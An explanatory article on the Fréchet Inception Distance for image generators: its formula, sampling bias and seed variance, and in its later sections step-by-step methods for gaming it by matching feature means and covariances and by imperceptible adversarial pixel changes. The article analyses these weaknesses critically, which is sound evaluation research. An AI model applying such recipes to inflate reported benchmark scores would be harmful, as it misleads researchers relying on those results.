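# Gaming the Fréchet Inception Distance by matching feature means and covariances

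## What FID measures and how it is computed

The Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) is the standard automatic score for systems that generate images. It compares a set of generated images with a reference set of real ones and gives a single number. Lower is nominally better, and zero is the best possible score. *GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule* (Heusel, Ramsauer and colleagues, 2017) introduced FID as a way to measure progress. The paper was mostly about how to train generative adversarial networks (GANs), in which one network produces images while a second learns to tell them from real ones. FID has stayed in use longer than the training method, and researchers now use it to decide which image generators count as state of the art.

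FID is a property of a whole set of images. No single picture has an FID.

### From an image to 2,048 numbers

FID compares image features rather than pixels. By default, the features come from Inception-v3, a classifier trained on ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs in a thousand classes. Software first resizes each image to the network's fixed input size, 299 by 299 pixels with three colour values per pixel. *A Study on the Evaluation of Generative Models* (2022) points out that resizing can cause aliasing artefacts. Two laboratories with different resizing code can therefore get different scores for the same generator.

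The image then passes through a long stack of convolutional layers. Roughly speaking, early layers respond to edges and textures, and later ones to parts and objects. The last pooling layer averages each of 2,048 channels over the whole image. A classifier would turn these averages into class probabilities, but FID uses them directly as the image's features.

Fifty thousand images give a cloud of 50,000 points in a space of 2,048 dimensions, and FID reduces the cloud to its mean and covariance. The mean is a list of 2,048 numbers, the average value of each feature. The covariance is a symmetric table of 2,048 rows and 2,048 columns, with about 2.1 million distinct entries. Its diagonal holds the variance of each feature (the square of its standard deviation), and the other entries measure how much each pair of features rises and falls together. FID uses only the mean and covariance, so two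 quite different clouds can share both and have an FID of zero.

### The formula

Write μ_r and Σ_r for the mean and covariance of the reference features, and μ_g and Σ_g for those of the generated ones. Then

FID = ‖μ_r − μ_g‖² + Tr(Σ_r + Σ_g − 2(Σ_r Σ_g)^(1/2))

The first term is the squared distance between the means, calculated by squaring the difference in each feature and adding up the results. In the second term, Tr stands for the trace, the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries, so Tr(Σ_r) is the total variance of the reference features. The power of one half is a matrix square root, the matrix that gives Σ_r Σ_g when multiplied by itself. If the two covariances are equal, that root is their common covariance and the second term is zero.

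The odd shape of the second term comes from optimal transport. Suppose we want to turn one distribution into another by moving probability around, and each bit of it costs the square of the distance it travels. The cost of the cheapest plan is the squared 2-Wasserstein distance. Any plan pairs each reference point X with a generated point Y, and its average cost expands to

E‖X − Y‖² = ‖μ_r − μ_g‖² + Tr(Σ_r) + Tr(Σ_g) − 2 Tr(Cov(X, Y))

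Only the last term depends on the pairing, so the optimal plan makes paired points vary together as much as possible. The two covariances limit this, since Tr(Cov(X, Y)) cannot exceed Tr((Σ_r Σ_g)^(1/2)). For two Gaussians, which are fully determined by their means and covariances, some pairing always reaches this limit, and substituting it gives the FID formula. FID is therefore exactly the squared 2-Wasserstein distance between two Gaussians fitted to the two clouds. For clouds of other shapes, the limit still holds but may not be reachable, so FID is a lower bound on the squared 2-Wasserstein distance between the clouds themselves.

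With a single feature the second term becomes σ_r² + σ_g² − 2σ_r σ_g, a perfect square, and the formula shrinks to

FID = (μ_r − μ_g)² + (σ_r − σ_g)²

Suppose a reference set has two images with feature values 2 and 8, and a generated set has two with values 3 and 5. The means are 5 and 4, and the standard deviations are 3 and 1. The score is the squared difference in means plus the squared difference in standard deviations, or 1² + 2² = 5. Optimal transport gives the same result, since moving 3 to 2 and 5 to 8 covers squared distances of 1 and 9, which average 5. If the generated values are stretched to 1 and 7, the standard deviations match and the score falls to 1. Adding one to both values then brings it to 0. With two points per set, a score of zero means the sets are identical, but with three or more, different sets can also score zero.

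Heusel and colleagues started from the fact that two distributions are the same when the averages of a rich enough family of functions agree. If the functions are polynomials, these averages are the moments, which form an infinite series. They deliberately used only the first two, the mean and covariance, "for practical reasons". They chose the Gaussian because it is the maximum-entropy distribution for a given mean and covariance, meaning it assumes nothing further. Real Inception features do not fit a Gaussian well. *Demystifying MMD GANs* (Bińkowski, Sutherland and colleagues, 2018) reports that they are never negative and that about 2% of them are typically exactly zero.

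Heusel and colleagues originally supported the score by testing it on damaged images. They took photographs of celebrities and added noise, blur, black rectangles, swirls or black and white specks, or replaced some of the photographs with ImageNet pictures. FID rose steadily with the amount of damage, while the older Inception Score, which doesn't use real images, fluctuated or even moved in the wrong direction. Bińkowski and colleagues repeated the comparison and found the Inception Score better behaved, so the contrast may depend on details of the set-up. Because nobody chose the damage with the score in mind, the tests are good evidence that careless degradation raises FID, but they don't show what happens when someone looks for changes that lower it.

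### Why 50,000 images

In practice, researchers estimate FID from samples. Heusel and colleagues generated 50,000 images per evaluation, and that number became the convention, partly because a covariance matrix estimated from 2,048 or fewer images cannot have full rank. Such a matrix shows no variation in some directions of feature space, even if the generator's images vary there. Berthet, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *MIND*, count this among FID's main drawbacks, and a usable estimate takes far more than 2,048 images.

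FID estimates are also biased upward. If two separate samples are drawn from the same pool of photographs, the true distance is zero, but the sample means and covariances differ slightly by chance. Because FID cannot go below zero, these errors always raise the score and cannot cancel out. The effect is tiny for one feature, where the squared error of the sample mean averages σ²/n, with σ² the feature's variance and n the number of images. But FID accumulates errors over 2,048 means and about two million covariance entries. When Bińkowski and colleagues compared the training and test images of CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, the score was about 8.1 at 10,000 images and was still falling as the sample size increased.

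Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) show in *Sample-Optimal Estimation of the Fréchet Inception Distance* that, for d Gaussian features, n samples and a known reference distribution, the worst-case bias of the usual estimate grows as d²/n, while its random scatter is only about the square root of d/n. With d at 2,048, d² is 4.2 million, or 84 times the customary sample. The result leaves out constant factors and covers the least favourable covariances, so it does not imply that every published FID is meaningless. In their ImageNet tests, though, the usual estimate sometimes stayed noticeably above the corrected ones even at 300,000 images.

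FID's sampling bias can distort comparisons even when every model is evaluated on 50,000 images. Chong and Forsyth (2019), in *Effectively Unbiased FID and Inception Score and where to find them*, showed that the bias is close to K/N for N images, where K differs between generators. Two GANs with identical architectures, trained independently, swapped FID rankings as N grew. Bińkowski and colleagues had already built a 2,048-dimensional example in which FID computed from 50,000 samples reliably ranked two models in the wrong order.

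Chong and Forsyth correct FID's sample-size bias by computing the score at several sample sizes, plotting it against 1/N, and extrapolating the line to 1/N = 0. Chen and colleagues describe the simplest version, which splits the sample into one third and two thirds, doubles the score of the larger part, and subtracts the score of the smaller. This removes the K/N term whatever the value of K. They also extend the method to higher-order terms, and one of their estimators needs 10,000 images to match the accuracy of Chong and Forsyth's at 50,000. These methods improve the estimate of FID but don't prevent gaming, because FID still compares only means and covariances, and matching them improves the corrected score just as much.

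### Real images do not score zero

Because of this bias, an FID means little without a real-real baseline, which is the score of one sample of real images against another. Bińkowski and colleagues found that real test images scored 2.49 for bedroom photographs and 2.25 for celebrity faces. On ImageNet, the usual reference set is the training set. Yang, Geng and colleagues (2026) found in *Representation Fréchet Loss for Visual Generation* that the 50,000 real validation images score 1.68 against it.

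Several recent generators have a lower FID than the validation images. Yang and colleagues evaluated all models with the same pipeline and got 1.17 for REPA-E, 1.16 for RAE-XL and 1.01 for BAR-L, none of which was trained on FID directly. People can still clearly tell the outputs from real images, so Yang and colleagues do not conclude that the outputs are more realistic than real ImageNet photographs. A score of 1.01 shows only that the mean and covariance of the generated features are closer to those of the training set than the validation images' are. Once a model scores below the validation images, a further drop in FID is weak evidence of better pictures.

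### How much FID moves by chance

Judging whether a drop in FID is a gain requires knowing how much the score varies when nothing has improved. For a fixed generator, this variation is small. Chong and Forsyth scored five GANs 50 times each, using a fresh sample of 50,000 images each time, and the standard deviations ranged from about 0.04 to 0.06.

In *The FID Lottery*, Dufour, Efros and Pérez (2026) trained SiT-B/2, a mid-sized transformer that generates images by gradually removing noise, 25 times on ImageNet. They changed only the random seed and scored each copy on ten separate samples. The average FID of a copy ranged from 33.75 to 35.42. The standard deviation was 0.44 between copies and 0.14 between samples from one copy, so retraining moved the score 3.2 times as much as resampling. Papers that report error bars usually compute them from repeated sampling, which misses most of this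 variation.

Dufour and colleagues then varied one source of randomness at a time. The noise that training adds at every step had the largest effect (a standard deviation of 0.34), followed by the initial weights (0.29) and the order of the training data (0.22). When they fixed all three, leaving only the small numerical differences between runs on several processors, the standard deviation fell to 0.05.

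Larger models and longer training did not reduce the variation between seeds much. Across four model sizes and up to two million training steps, the standard deviation between seeds stayed at roughly 1 to 2% of the score, with a median of 1.3%. Tuning the guidance strength, a sampling setting that trades variety for fidelity, separately for each seed and sample lowered the average FID of the 25 models to 7.42 and the relative spread to 0.67%. It also changed which seeds scored best. Chance differences between seeds can look like progress, since the best run of the largest model scored as well after one million steps as the worst run did after two million.

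Dufour and colleagues are not entirely consistent about how big a gap in FID should count. They describe differences below about 1.3% as inconclusive in the abstract, use 2% in their advice to practitioners, and ask for confirmation with several seeds below 3 to 4% in the section on scale. A 2% threshold seems fair for comparing separately trained models, though they tested only one model family on one dataset. It probably should not be applied to the best-scoring models, because 2% of a score of 1.5 is 0.03, which is less than the resampling noise that Chong and Forsyth measured on older generators. When someone edits and rescores a fixed batch of images, no model is retrained, so the change should be judged against the starting score and the real-real baseline rather than the seed-to-seed spread.

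### Adversarial perturbations

Random variation changes FID by a few per cent, but deliberate manipulation can change it much more. The best-known method comes from research on fooling classifiers. It uses adversarial perturbations, which are changes to an image's pixels computed to shift a network's output a long way while the image looks the same to a person.

Such changes exist largely because images have so many pixels. Inception-v3 takes 299 × 299 × 3 = 268,203 input values. If a feature were a simple weighted sum of these values, changing one of them by a single brightness level (out of 255) might move the feature by only 0.00001. No viewer would notice a change of one level. But if every value moved one level in whichever direction raises the feature, the effects would add up to a rise of about 2.7. Random changes of the same size would mostly cancel and typically shift the feature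 by about 0.005, roughly 500 times less. This is why a network can cope well with ordinary noise, which never lines up with the weights in hundreds of thousands of places at once, and still be easy to fool with a change designed to do so.

A real network is not a weighted sum, though close to any given image it behaves roughly like one, and its gradient supplies the weights. Projected gradient descent exploits this. The attacker fixes a limit, say two brightness levels per pixel value, and writes down a loss, a number to make small. To change an image's features, the loss can be the squared distance between the current features and a chosen target. The procedure then repeats a short loop:

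1. Compute how the loss would respond to a small change in each pixel value. This is the same calculation that trains a network, except that the weights stay fixed and the image changes.
2. Move every pixel value a small step in the direction that lowers the loss.
3. Pull any value that has strayed beyond the limit back to the edge of it, and keep all values within the valid brightness range. This is the projection.

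The steps have to be small because the gradient is only accurate near the current image, so the loop may run for tens or hundreds of rounds.

FID is easy to attack. The weights of Inception-v3 are public and the same for everyone, so the attacker doesn't have to guess them. Bińkowski and colleagues remarked in 2018 that fixed representations "can easily be tricked" in this way, though their concern was with training generators, not scoring them. FID also depends on the features only through their mean and covariance, so the attacker can use any set of target features with the right mean and covariance and doesn't have to give any one image particular features.

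## Different sets of features with the same mean and covariance

An attacker who needs target features with a given mean and covariance can choose from many different sets. Fifty thousand images have 50,000 × 2,048 feature values, or about 102 million numbers, while the mean and covariance fix only about 2.1 million quantities. Roughly speaking, 100 million numbers can still vary while FID stays at zero.

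*Shaping Useful Noise* (2026), a paper on synthetic images for pretraining, compares two one-dimensional distributions. One takes the values −1 and 1 with equal probability. The other takes −√2, 0 and √2 with probabilities 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4. Both have mean 0 and variance 1, so the FID between them is zero even though they have no value in common. The same is true of two sets of four images if a single feature has the values −1, −1, 1 and 1 in one set and −√2, 0, 0 and √2 in the other.

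Such sets are easy to draw when there are only two features. Vashist, Santhosh and colleagues (2026), in *The Fault in Our Metrics*, draw two different pentagons of points with a Fréchet distance of zero. A regular pentagon has the same variance in every direction, so rotating it about its centre moves all five points without changing their mean or covariance. *FLD+* (2024) compares a round Gaussian cloud with a mixture of four Gaussian clusters. Such a mixture could have equal clusters centred at (±0.8, ±0.8), each with a variance of 0.36 in every direction. The positions of the clusters contribute 0.8² = 0.64 to the variance of each coordinate and the spread inside them adds 0.36, for a total of 1, the same as for a standard Gaussian. The coordinates are uncorrelated in both clouds.

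Bińkowski and colleagues accordingly called FID a pseudometric, the mathematical term for a distance that can be zero between two different things.

### A different distribution always exists

These examples are instances of a general result that Chen (2026) proved in *What FID Hides*. (Hao Chen, a statistician, is not the Chen of the sampling-bias paper.) For any distribution P of features whose variances are finite and not all zero, there is another distribution Q with the same mean and covariance (Proposition 1). Any score that depends only on means and covariances and is zero when they agree, such as FID, must therefore be zero for P and Q.

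The condition on the variances rules out a trivial exception, in which every variance is zero. All images would then have identical features, so the mean alone would determine the distribution.

The proof has two cases. If P is not Gaussian, then the Gaussian Q with the same mean and covariance is a different distribution. Real Inception features fall under this case because they are never negative, while a Gaussian with nonzero variance gives some probability to negative values.

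If P is already Gaussian, that choice of Q would just give P back, so Chen builds Q from coin tosses instead:

1. Split the covariance Σ into its eigenvectors and eigenvalues. The eigenvectors u₁, …, u_r are perpendicular directions of length one along which the features are uncorrelated, and the eigenvalue λᵢ is the variance along uᵢ. Only directions with non-zero variance count, and r is their number.
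2. Toss a fair coin for each direction, and let εᵢ be +1 for heads and −1 for tails.
3. Start at the mean μ and move a distance √λᵢ along each uᵢ, forwards for heads and backwards for tails. The result is the point μ + √λ₁ε₁u₁ + … + √λ_r ε_r u_r.

Each εᵢ averages zero, so Q has mean μ. The deviation along uᵢ always has size √λᵢ, so the variance in that direction is λᵢ. The εᵢ are independent, so different directions are uncorrelated. The covariance is therefore exactly Σ. But Q has at most 2^r possible points, whereas a Gaussian with nonzero variance gives every single point probability zero, so Q is not Gaussian and cannot equal P.

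A Gaussian with mean zero and covariance diag(4, 1) has a variance of 4 along the first axis, 1 along the second and no correlation between them. Choosing the signs in (±2, ±1) by independent fair coin tosses gives the four corners of a rectangle, each with probability 1/4. These four points have the same mean and covariance as the Gaussian, so the FID between the two distributions is zero.

Chen presents the proposition as a general statement of a weakness that several earlier papers had shown by example. It is useful because it covers every reference distribution. No choice of reference photographs or feature network can make a score based only on the mean and covariance a proper metric. The proposition doesn't apply to the Kernel Inception Distance (KID), a rival score on the same features, but KID is also zero when the means, covariances and third-order moments all match.

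### Two points for each direction

The coin-toss distribution is impractical as a list of targets for an attacker because its 2,048 directions give 2^2048 possible points, far too many to assign an image to each. The construction in Proposition 4.1 of Berthet and colleagues uses only two points per direction, or 4,096 in all.

Write T for the trace of Σ, which equals the sum of the eigenvalues. For each eigenvector uᵢ, the construction uses the points

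μ + √T uᵢ and μ − √T uᵢ, each with probability λᵢ/(2T).

The two probabilities for direction i add up to λᵢ/T, and summing over all directions gives T/T = 1, so these are valid probabilities. The two points in each pair are equally likely and lie equally far from μ on opposite sides, so the mean is μ.

The covariance is the average over all points of the deviation from the mean times its own transpose. A deviation of ±√T uᵢ gives T uᵢuᵢᵀ for either sign. The pair has total probability λᵢ/T, so it contributes λᵢuᵢuᵢᵀ. The r pairs sum to λ₁u₁u₁ᵀ + … + λ_r u_r u_rᵀ, which is the eigendecomposition of Σ. The mean and covariance both match, so FID is zero.

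For the covariance diag(4, 1), T is 5 and √T is about 2.236. The points are (±2.236, 0), with probability 0.4 each, and (0, ±2.236), with probability 0.1 each. The variance is 0.4 × 5 + 0.4 × 5 = 4 along the first axis and 0.1 × 5 + 0.1 × 5 = 1 along the second. Every point has a zero coordinate, so the covariance between the axes is zero.

All the points lie at distance √T from the mean. This is also the root-mean-square distance of the real features from their mean, so none of the points is unusually far out. The variance differs between directions only because the points have different probabilities.

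### What happens when every image counts equally

Ordinary FID software gives each image the same weight, so it can't use these probabilities. If the four points in the example each count for 1/4, the variance along both axes is 2.5. The covariance is then diag(2.5, 2.5) instead of diag(4, 1), and FID is (2 − 1.581)² + (1 − 1.581)², or about 0.51. In general, equal weights replace every eigenvalue with the average eigenvalue.

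Berthet and colleagues state that a batch that hits every target has zero FID when its images are weighted by the stated probabilities. If the images are weighted equally, as is ordinary, the same batch would reach zero only if all the eigenvalues were equal. One way to fix this is to repeat images. In the example, ten images would be enough, with four at each of (±2.236, 0) and one at each of (0, ±2.236).

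A neater repair changes the distances instead of the weights. The following version is a derivation made here, not a result from Berthet and colleagues. Give each of the 2r points the weight 1/(2r), and place them at

μ + √(rλᵢ) uᵢ and μ − √(rλᵢ) uᵢ.

Each pair is still symmetric about μ, so the mean is μ. A pair has total weight 1/r and its points lie at squared distance rλᵢ from μ, so it contributes λᵢuᵢuᵢᵀ to the covariance, as before. In the example, r is 2, and the distances are √8 = 2.828 along the first axis and √2 = 1.414 along the second. The variances are (8 + 8 + 0 + 0)/4 = 4 and (0 + 0 + 2 + 2)/4 = 1.

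| Points | Weights | Resulting covariance |
|---|---|---|
| (±2, ±1) | 0.25 each | diag(4, 1) |
| (±2.236, 0) and (0, ±2.236) | 0.4, 0.4, 0.1, 0.1 | diag(4, 1) |
| (±2.236, 0) and (0, ±2.236) | 0.25 each | diag(2.5, 2.5) |
| (±2.828, 0) and (0, ±1.414) | 0.25 each | diag(4, 1) |

The usual FID estimate divides by n − 1 rather than n when it computes a covariance, which makes the covariance slightly too large. Multiplying all the distances by √((n − 1)/n) corrects this. With 4,096 points, the distances shrink by about 0.01%.

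Engineers who track moving objects have long used point sets of this kind. In *A New Method for the Nonlinear Transformation of Means and Covariances* (2000), Julier, Uhlmann and Durrant-Whyte represent the uncertainty about an object's state by a few symmetric "sigma points" with the right mean and covariance, then pass each point through the equations of motion. *Statistical Finite Elements via Interacting Particle Langevin Dynamics* (2024) gives a common formula for the points, with an adjustable constant. Setting that constant to zero removes the central point and leaves the equal-weight set above. Replacing a whole distribution with a handful of points is convenient in tracking, but it exposes a weakness in FID, which cannot distinguish the points from the full distribution because it uses only the mean and covariance.

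Minnozzi and Sagliano (2026), in *A Unified Unscented Transform for Uncertainty Quantification and Propagation*, note that sigma points can land outside the range of values that the variables can take. Inception features cannot be negative. If two points are placed symmetrically about the mean, one of them will be negative in any feature where their distance from the mean is greater than the mean itself. So if a feature's standard deviation exceeds its mean, as happens when it is usually near zero and occasionally large, some of the targets must be negative, and no image can reach those exactly.

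The two propositions therefore apply to the FID formula and don't prove that images can produce such features. Berthet and colleagues changed pixels to move the images' features toward their points and got close enough to cut FID substantially, but the algebra alone doesn't guarantee that.

### Tests on real features

Chen tested the weakness on features from real images, again without producing any pictures. One test starts with a bimodal set of feature vectors, which has two separate clusters, and gives it exactly the mean and covariance of the features of 2,500 reference images from CIFAR-10. The standard method, called recolouring, first subtracts the set's own mean and multiplies by the inverse square root of its covariance, which leaves a variance of 1 in every direction and no correlations. It then multiplies by the square root of the reference covariance and adds the reference mean.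 This works for almost any starting shape, as long as there are more feature vectors than dimensions, and the test's 2,500 vectors are just over the 2,048 dimensions.

The recoloured set had an FID of 0.003, while 2,500 held-out real images had an FID of 19.5. The means and covariances match by construction, so the 0.003 is probably rounding error. Results were similar on Tiny-ImageNet, a collection of small photographs in 200 classes, where the FID was 0.002 for the bimodal set and 25.9 for real images.

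Chen also tested whether FID still rises as features become less realistic, in which case a score of zero for one odd set might matter little. The test used samples of 200 CIFAR-10 images, kept only the 128 directions with the most variance, and compared mild and severe versions of the same distortion. When the distortion shifted the mean, FID was higher for the severe version in 98 of 100 pairs. Four other distortions left the mean and covariance in place: nonlinear dependence between features, lopsided distributions, heavy or light tails, and splitting into clusters. For these, FID was higher for the severe version in only 45 to 55 of 100 pairs, no better than chance.

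In another test, which resembles a generator repeating itself, Chen replaced up to half of a real sample with slightly altered copies drawn from the same sample, then restored its original mean and covariance. Because the mean and covariance are unchanged, the altered sample has the same FID as the original, however many near-copies it contains. The rank correlation between FID and the share of near-copies stayed between −0.10 and 0.06, depending on how much the copies differed from their originals.

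These tests are good evidence that FID misses large changes in the distribution of features. They are weaker evidence of how often such changes occur in practice. An ordinary generator that produces too many near-copies or an odd cluster will usually also get the mean and covariance slightly wrong, which FID can detect. The moments match exactly only when a person or an optimisation procedure makes them match.

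### Matching the reference sample or the population

The reference set is a sample from a larger population, such as all the photographs its compilers could have collected. Its mean and covariance differ a little from the population's, and an attacker can try to match either the reference set's values or the population's.

Suppose a single feature has variance σ² in the population. If a reference set of m images and a generated set of n images are independent random samples from that population, the squared difference between their means averages σ²/m + σ²/n. Giving the generated set exactly the same mean as the reference set removes both terms. Drawing the generated features at random from a distribution centred on the reference mean removes only σ²/m, and drawing them from a distribution with the population mean removes neither term. Errors in the covariance follow much the same pattern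 in large samples.

Chen's tests include an example of each kind. The Gaussian rows use random draws from a Gaussian fitted to the reference sample, with features reduced to 128 dimensions. DINO, a feature network trained without class labels, gives scores on a different scale from Inception's.

| Reference images and features | Images per set | Constructed set | Real images | Constructed set's score |
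|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, Inception | 2,500 | Bimodal, exact reference moments | 19.5 | 0.003 |
| Tiny-ImageNet, Inception | 2,500 | Bimodal, exact reference moments | 25.9 | 0.002 |
| CIFAR-10, Inception | 2,500 | Draws from fitted Gaussian | 2.52 | 1.16 |
| Tiny-ImageNet, Inception | 2,500 | Draws from fitted Gaussian | 2.88 | 1.29 |
| CIFAR-10, DINO | 2,500 | Draws from fitted Gaussian | 76.5 | 33.9 |
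| Tiny-ImageNet, DINO | 2,500 | Draws from fitted Gaussian | 113.8 | 53.6 |
| CIFAR-10, Inception | 2,000 | Bimodal, population moments | 24.3 | 24.5 |
| CIFAR-10, Inception | 25,000 | Bimodal, population moments | 1.99 | 2.00 |

The fitted Gaussian scores 44 to 47% of the real-real baseline in all four cases. The single-feature calculation predicts about half, because only one of the two sampling errors remains. The scores may fall slightly below half because a covariance estimated from Gaussian draws is less noisy than one estimated from heavy-tailed data. The Gaussian scores better than the held-out photographs only because it was fitted to the reference sample's mean and covariance.

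The last two rows show that collecting more images doesn't help FID distinguish the two kinds of features. The bimodal samples come from a fixed distribution with the population's mean and covariance, so they have the same sampling errors as real images. Both scores fall about twelvefold as the samples grow from 2,000 to 25,000, in line with the 1/N rule of Chong and Forsyth, and would approach zero if the samples kept growing. A test that Chen designed to respond to more than the mean and covariance still distinguished the two kinds of features in all 20 trials at 2,000 images.

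Vashist and colleagues scored random subsets of the real ImageNet training images against the full training set of 1.2 million. The subsets scored 4.13 with 10,000 images, 1.37 with 30,000 and 0.85 with 50,000. The score is roughly inversely proportional to the number of images (the products are 41,300, 41,100 and 42,500), so nearly all of it is sampling error. An attacker who placed 4,096 feature vectors by the equal-weight formula would score practically zero, well below the 0.85 for 50,000 real photographs from the reference set itself.

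With finite samples, a slight lack of variety can also improve FID. When Chen pulled 2,500 real feature vectors 10% closer to their mean, FID fell from 19.50 to 19.43. Shrinking a sample also reduces its random errors, which can outweigh the small mismatch in variance it introduces. With samples of 200, FID was higher for the more severely shrunken set in only 27 of 100 pairs, so it usually ranked the two sets in the wrong order.

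Copying the reference moments is easy because evaluators often compute them once for a public dataset and reuse them for every generator, as Chen and colleagues note in their work on sampling bias. Switching to a fresh, secret reference sample would remove only part of the advantage. A set that matches the old reference sample has the same mean and covariance as those real images, so it must get the same FID as they do against any new reference. The FID of Chen's bimodal CIFAR-10 set would rise from 0.003 to about 19.5, level with real photographs.

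## Lowering FID with pixel changes too small to see

In May 2026 Berthet and colleagues, a team at Google DeepMind, used the two-point construction to attack FID with actual images. They made 4,096 copies of one picture and adjusted the pixels of each copy until FID fell to 11.2% of its starting value. In the examples they print, the altered copies look the same as the original. The experiment was part of their case for MIND, their proposed replacement for FID.

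### From target features to pixels

The attack has five steps:

1. Run real images through Inception-v3 and compute the mean μ and covariance Σ of their features. Berthet and colleagues used 50,000 images for the reference statistics in their evaluation.
2. Build 4,096 target vectors from μ and Σ, two for each of the 2,048 eigenvectors.
3. Make 4,096 copies of one image and give each copy a different target.
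4. Change the pixels of each copy by gradient descent, so that its features move towards its target.
5. Compute the FID of the altered copies against the reference statistics.

Write aᵢ for the pixels of copy i, ψ(aᵢ) for its features and vᵢ for its target. Step 4 then minimises the loss

ℓ = ‖ψ(a₁) − v₁‖² + ‖ψ(a₂) − v₂‖² + … + ‖ψ(a₄₀₉₆) − v₄₀₉₆‖²

Each term adds up 2,048 squared errors, one per feature. At Inception's input size, an image has about 131 pixel values per feature. Many different pixel changes would therefore have nearly the same effect on the features, and the attacker needs only one that is too small to see.

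The loss doesn't mention FID, but lowering it does force FID down. FID cannot exceed the average cost of any pairing between two sets of features, because it is a lower bound on the cost of the cheapest one. If we pair each altered copy with its own target, and use the fact that the targets have the reference mean and covariance, we get

FID ≤ π₁‖ψ(a₁) − v₁‖² + … + π₄₀₉₆‖ψ(a₄₀₉₆) − v₄₀₉₆‖²

where πᵢ is the probability that the construction gives to target i. (Berthet and colleagues don't state this bound, but it follows from the optimal-transport reading of FID.) At the start the two sides are equal, because identical copies have identical features and every pairing costs the same.

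FID can drop a lot even if the copies don't get very close to their targets. Suppose the features of every copy move two thirds of the way straight to their target. The error in the mean and the shortfall in the standard deviation along every eigenvector then both shrink to a third. FID squares both, so it falls to a ninth, or 11.1%, of its original value. This is almost exactly the published result, although the real copies did not all fall short in this uniform way.

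### One image at a time or the whole set together

The loss has one term per copy, and changing one copy affects only its own term, so an attacker can solve the 4,096 problems separately, in any order and on any number of machines. Berthet and colleagues needed about ten minutes on four TPUs, Google's chips for neural networks, or roughly 0.6 seconds of one chip's time per image. At that rate, the 50,000 images of a standard FID evaluation would take about two hours on the same four chips.

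The obvious alternative is to skip the targets and minimise the mismatch in the moments directly. With μ_a and Σ_a for the mean and covariance of the altered set, a simple joint loss is

L = ‖μ_a − μ‖² + ‖Σ_a − Σ‖²

where the second term adds up the squared differences between the entries of the two covariance matrices. Chen took the joint approach with 512 images that started as random noise. If fᵢ is the feature vector of image i and n is the number of images, the gradient of L with respect to fᵢ is

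(2/n)(μ_a − μ) + (4/n)(Σ_a − Σ)(fᵢ − μ_a)

Both μ_a and Σ_a depend on every image in the set, so the attacker can no longer optimize each image independently. Before each update to an image, the attacker has to recompute the features of all the others.

In exchange, the joint loss imposes far fewer conditions. Separate targets impose 4,096 × 2,048, or about 8.4 million, while the mean and covariance impose only about 2.1 million. No image has to reach a particular point in feature space, so each can move to whichever point is easiest to reach by changing its pixels, as long as the whole set has the right mean and covariance.

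The joint loss would fail, however, from the starting point that Berthet and colleagues chose. When all the copies are identical, every fᵢ equals μ_a, the second part of the gradient vanishes, and every copy receives the same gradient. The copies would therefore stay identical, and the set would never gain any variance. Adding a little random noise to each copy first would make the copies differ, but assigning each copy its own target does this without added noise.

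### How small the changes were

Berthet and colleagues show two of the 4,096 copies before and after the attack, along with the difference between the two versions multiplied by 100. At that magnification, a change of one brightness level appears as 100 levels out of 255, and a change of three levels exceeds the scale. The need for so much magnification suggests that most pixel values changed by about one level or less, but the researchers do not report the average or largest change. They also did not test whether viewers could tell altered copies from the original, so the two printed examples are the only direct evidence that the changes are invisible.

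Unlike projected gradient descent, the published procedure doesn't limit how much a pixel can change, and its loss doesn't penalize large changes. The changes probably stay small because the search starts at the original picture and nothing in the loss pushes it further than is needed to match the features. If features were a linear function of the pixels, plain gradient descent from the original would end at the smallest change that reaches the target, measured by the sum of squared pixel differences. Real networks are only roughly linear, so small changes are likely but not guaranteed.

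Earlier experiments that limited how far each pixel could change make the claim easier to believe. In *Adversarial Manipulation of Deep Representations* (2016), Sabour, Cao and colleagues took pairs of unrelated photographs and altered the first until its features resembled those of the second. They changed no pixel value by more than 10 levels out of 255 and found the visible distortion negligible. One of their targets was the last pooling layer of GoogLeNet, a forerunner of Inception-v3, and FID uses the same kind of layer. In 87 of 100 random pairs, the altered photograph had the same three nearest neighbours in feature space as the photograph it imitated, and in every pair the two shared at least two of the three.

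Ten levels is much more than the magnified differences suggest for the DeepMind images. Alfarra, Pérez and colleagues tested tighter limits in *On the Robustness of Quality Measures for GANs*, but their attack raises FID instead of lowering it. They used 100 steps of projected gradient descent to alter ImageNet photographs so that their features moved as far as possible from where they started. With a limit of 0.005 on the change to each pixel value, the altered set had an FID of 3,013 against the originals, and with a limit of 0.01 it had an FID of 7,929. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, as usual, these limits are about 1.3 and 2.5 brightness levels. By the same pairing argument, an FID of 7,929 means that the features moved by a root-mean-square distance of at least 89.

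The effect was much weaker on CIFAR-10, where the same two limits gave scores of 142 and 473. This fits the explanation that such attacks work by adding up many tiny changes, since a CIFAR-10 image has only 3,072 pixel values, compared with about 150,000 for the ImageNet images in this test. But the two datasets also differ in other ways, so the comparison isn't a clean test of that explanation.

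These results show that pixel changes of one or two levels can move Inception features very far, but not that they can move the features to a chosen point. An attacker with a target has to match 2,048 numbers at once, while one who only wants to get away from the original can follow whichever direction is easiest. Berthet and colleagues don't report repeating their attack under several pixel limits, which would have measured how hard it is to reach a target.

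Berthet and colleagues also report no score after rounding the altered images to whole brightness levels. Gradient descent works with fractional values, but an ordinary 8-bit image file stores only whole levels from 0 to 255. A change of 0.7 of a level becomes a full level when the file is saved, and a change of 0.3 disappears. In the extreme case where every change was below half a level, saving the 4,096 altered copies would turn them all back into the same picture, and FID would return to its starting value. The 11.2% may therefore apply only to unsaved images, though an attacker could probably avoid the problem by allowing slightly larger changes, since the limit that Sabour and colleagues used is twenty times the rounding threshold. Resizing and compression could disturb the changes in similar ways.

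### What the starting score measured

The 11.2% is a ratio, and its meaning depends on the score at the start. A set made of one repeated image has no variance at all. If f is the image's feature vector, the formula for FID reduces to

FID at the start = ‖f − μ‖² + Tr(Σ)

The first term is the distance of this picture from the average real picture. The second is the total variance of the reference set, all of which counts as error because the copies have no variance. For a photograph drawn from the reference distribution, the first term also averages Tr(Σ), so a typical starting score is about 2 Tr(Σ).

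The experiment starts from 4,096 copies of one picture, a set that rightly gets a terrible FID. The attack gives the set's features a false variety while the pictures still look the same to a viewer. This clearly shows that a set's FID can improve without any visible gain in variety. It shows much less about how far a researcher could improve the published score of a real model, because no working image generator produces such a set.

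Berthet and colleagues report the same percentages in the paper and on their conference poster, without the absolute scores that would help interpret them. They also don't report what 4,096 real images would have scored in the same set-up, so there is no real-real baseline.

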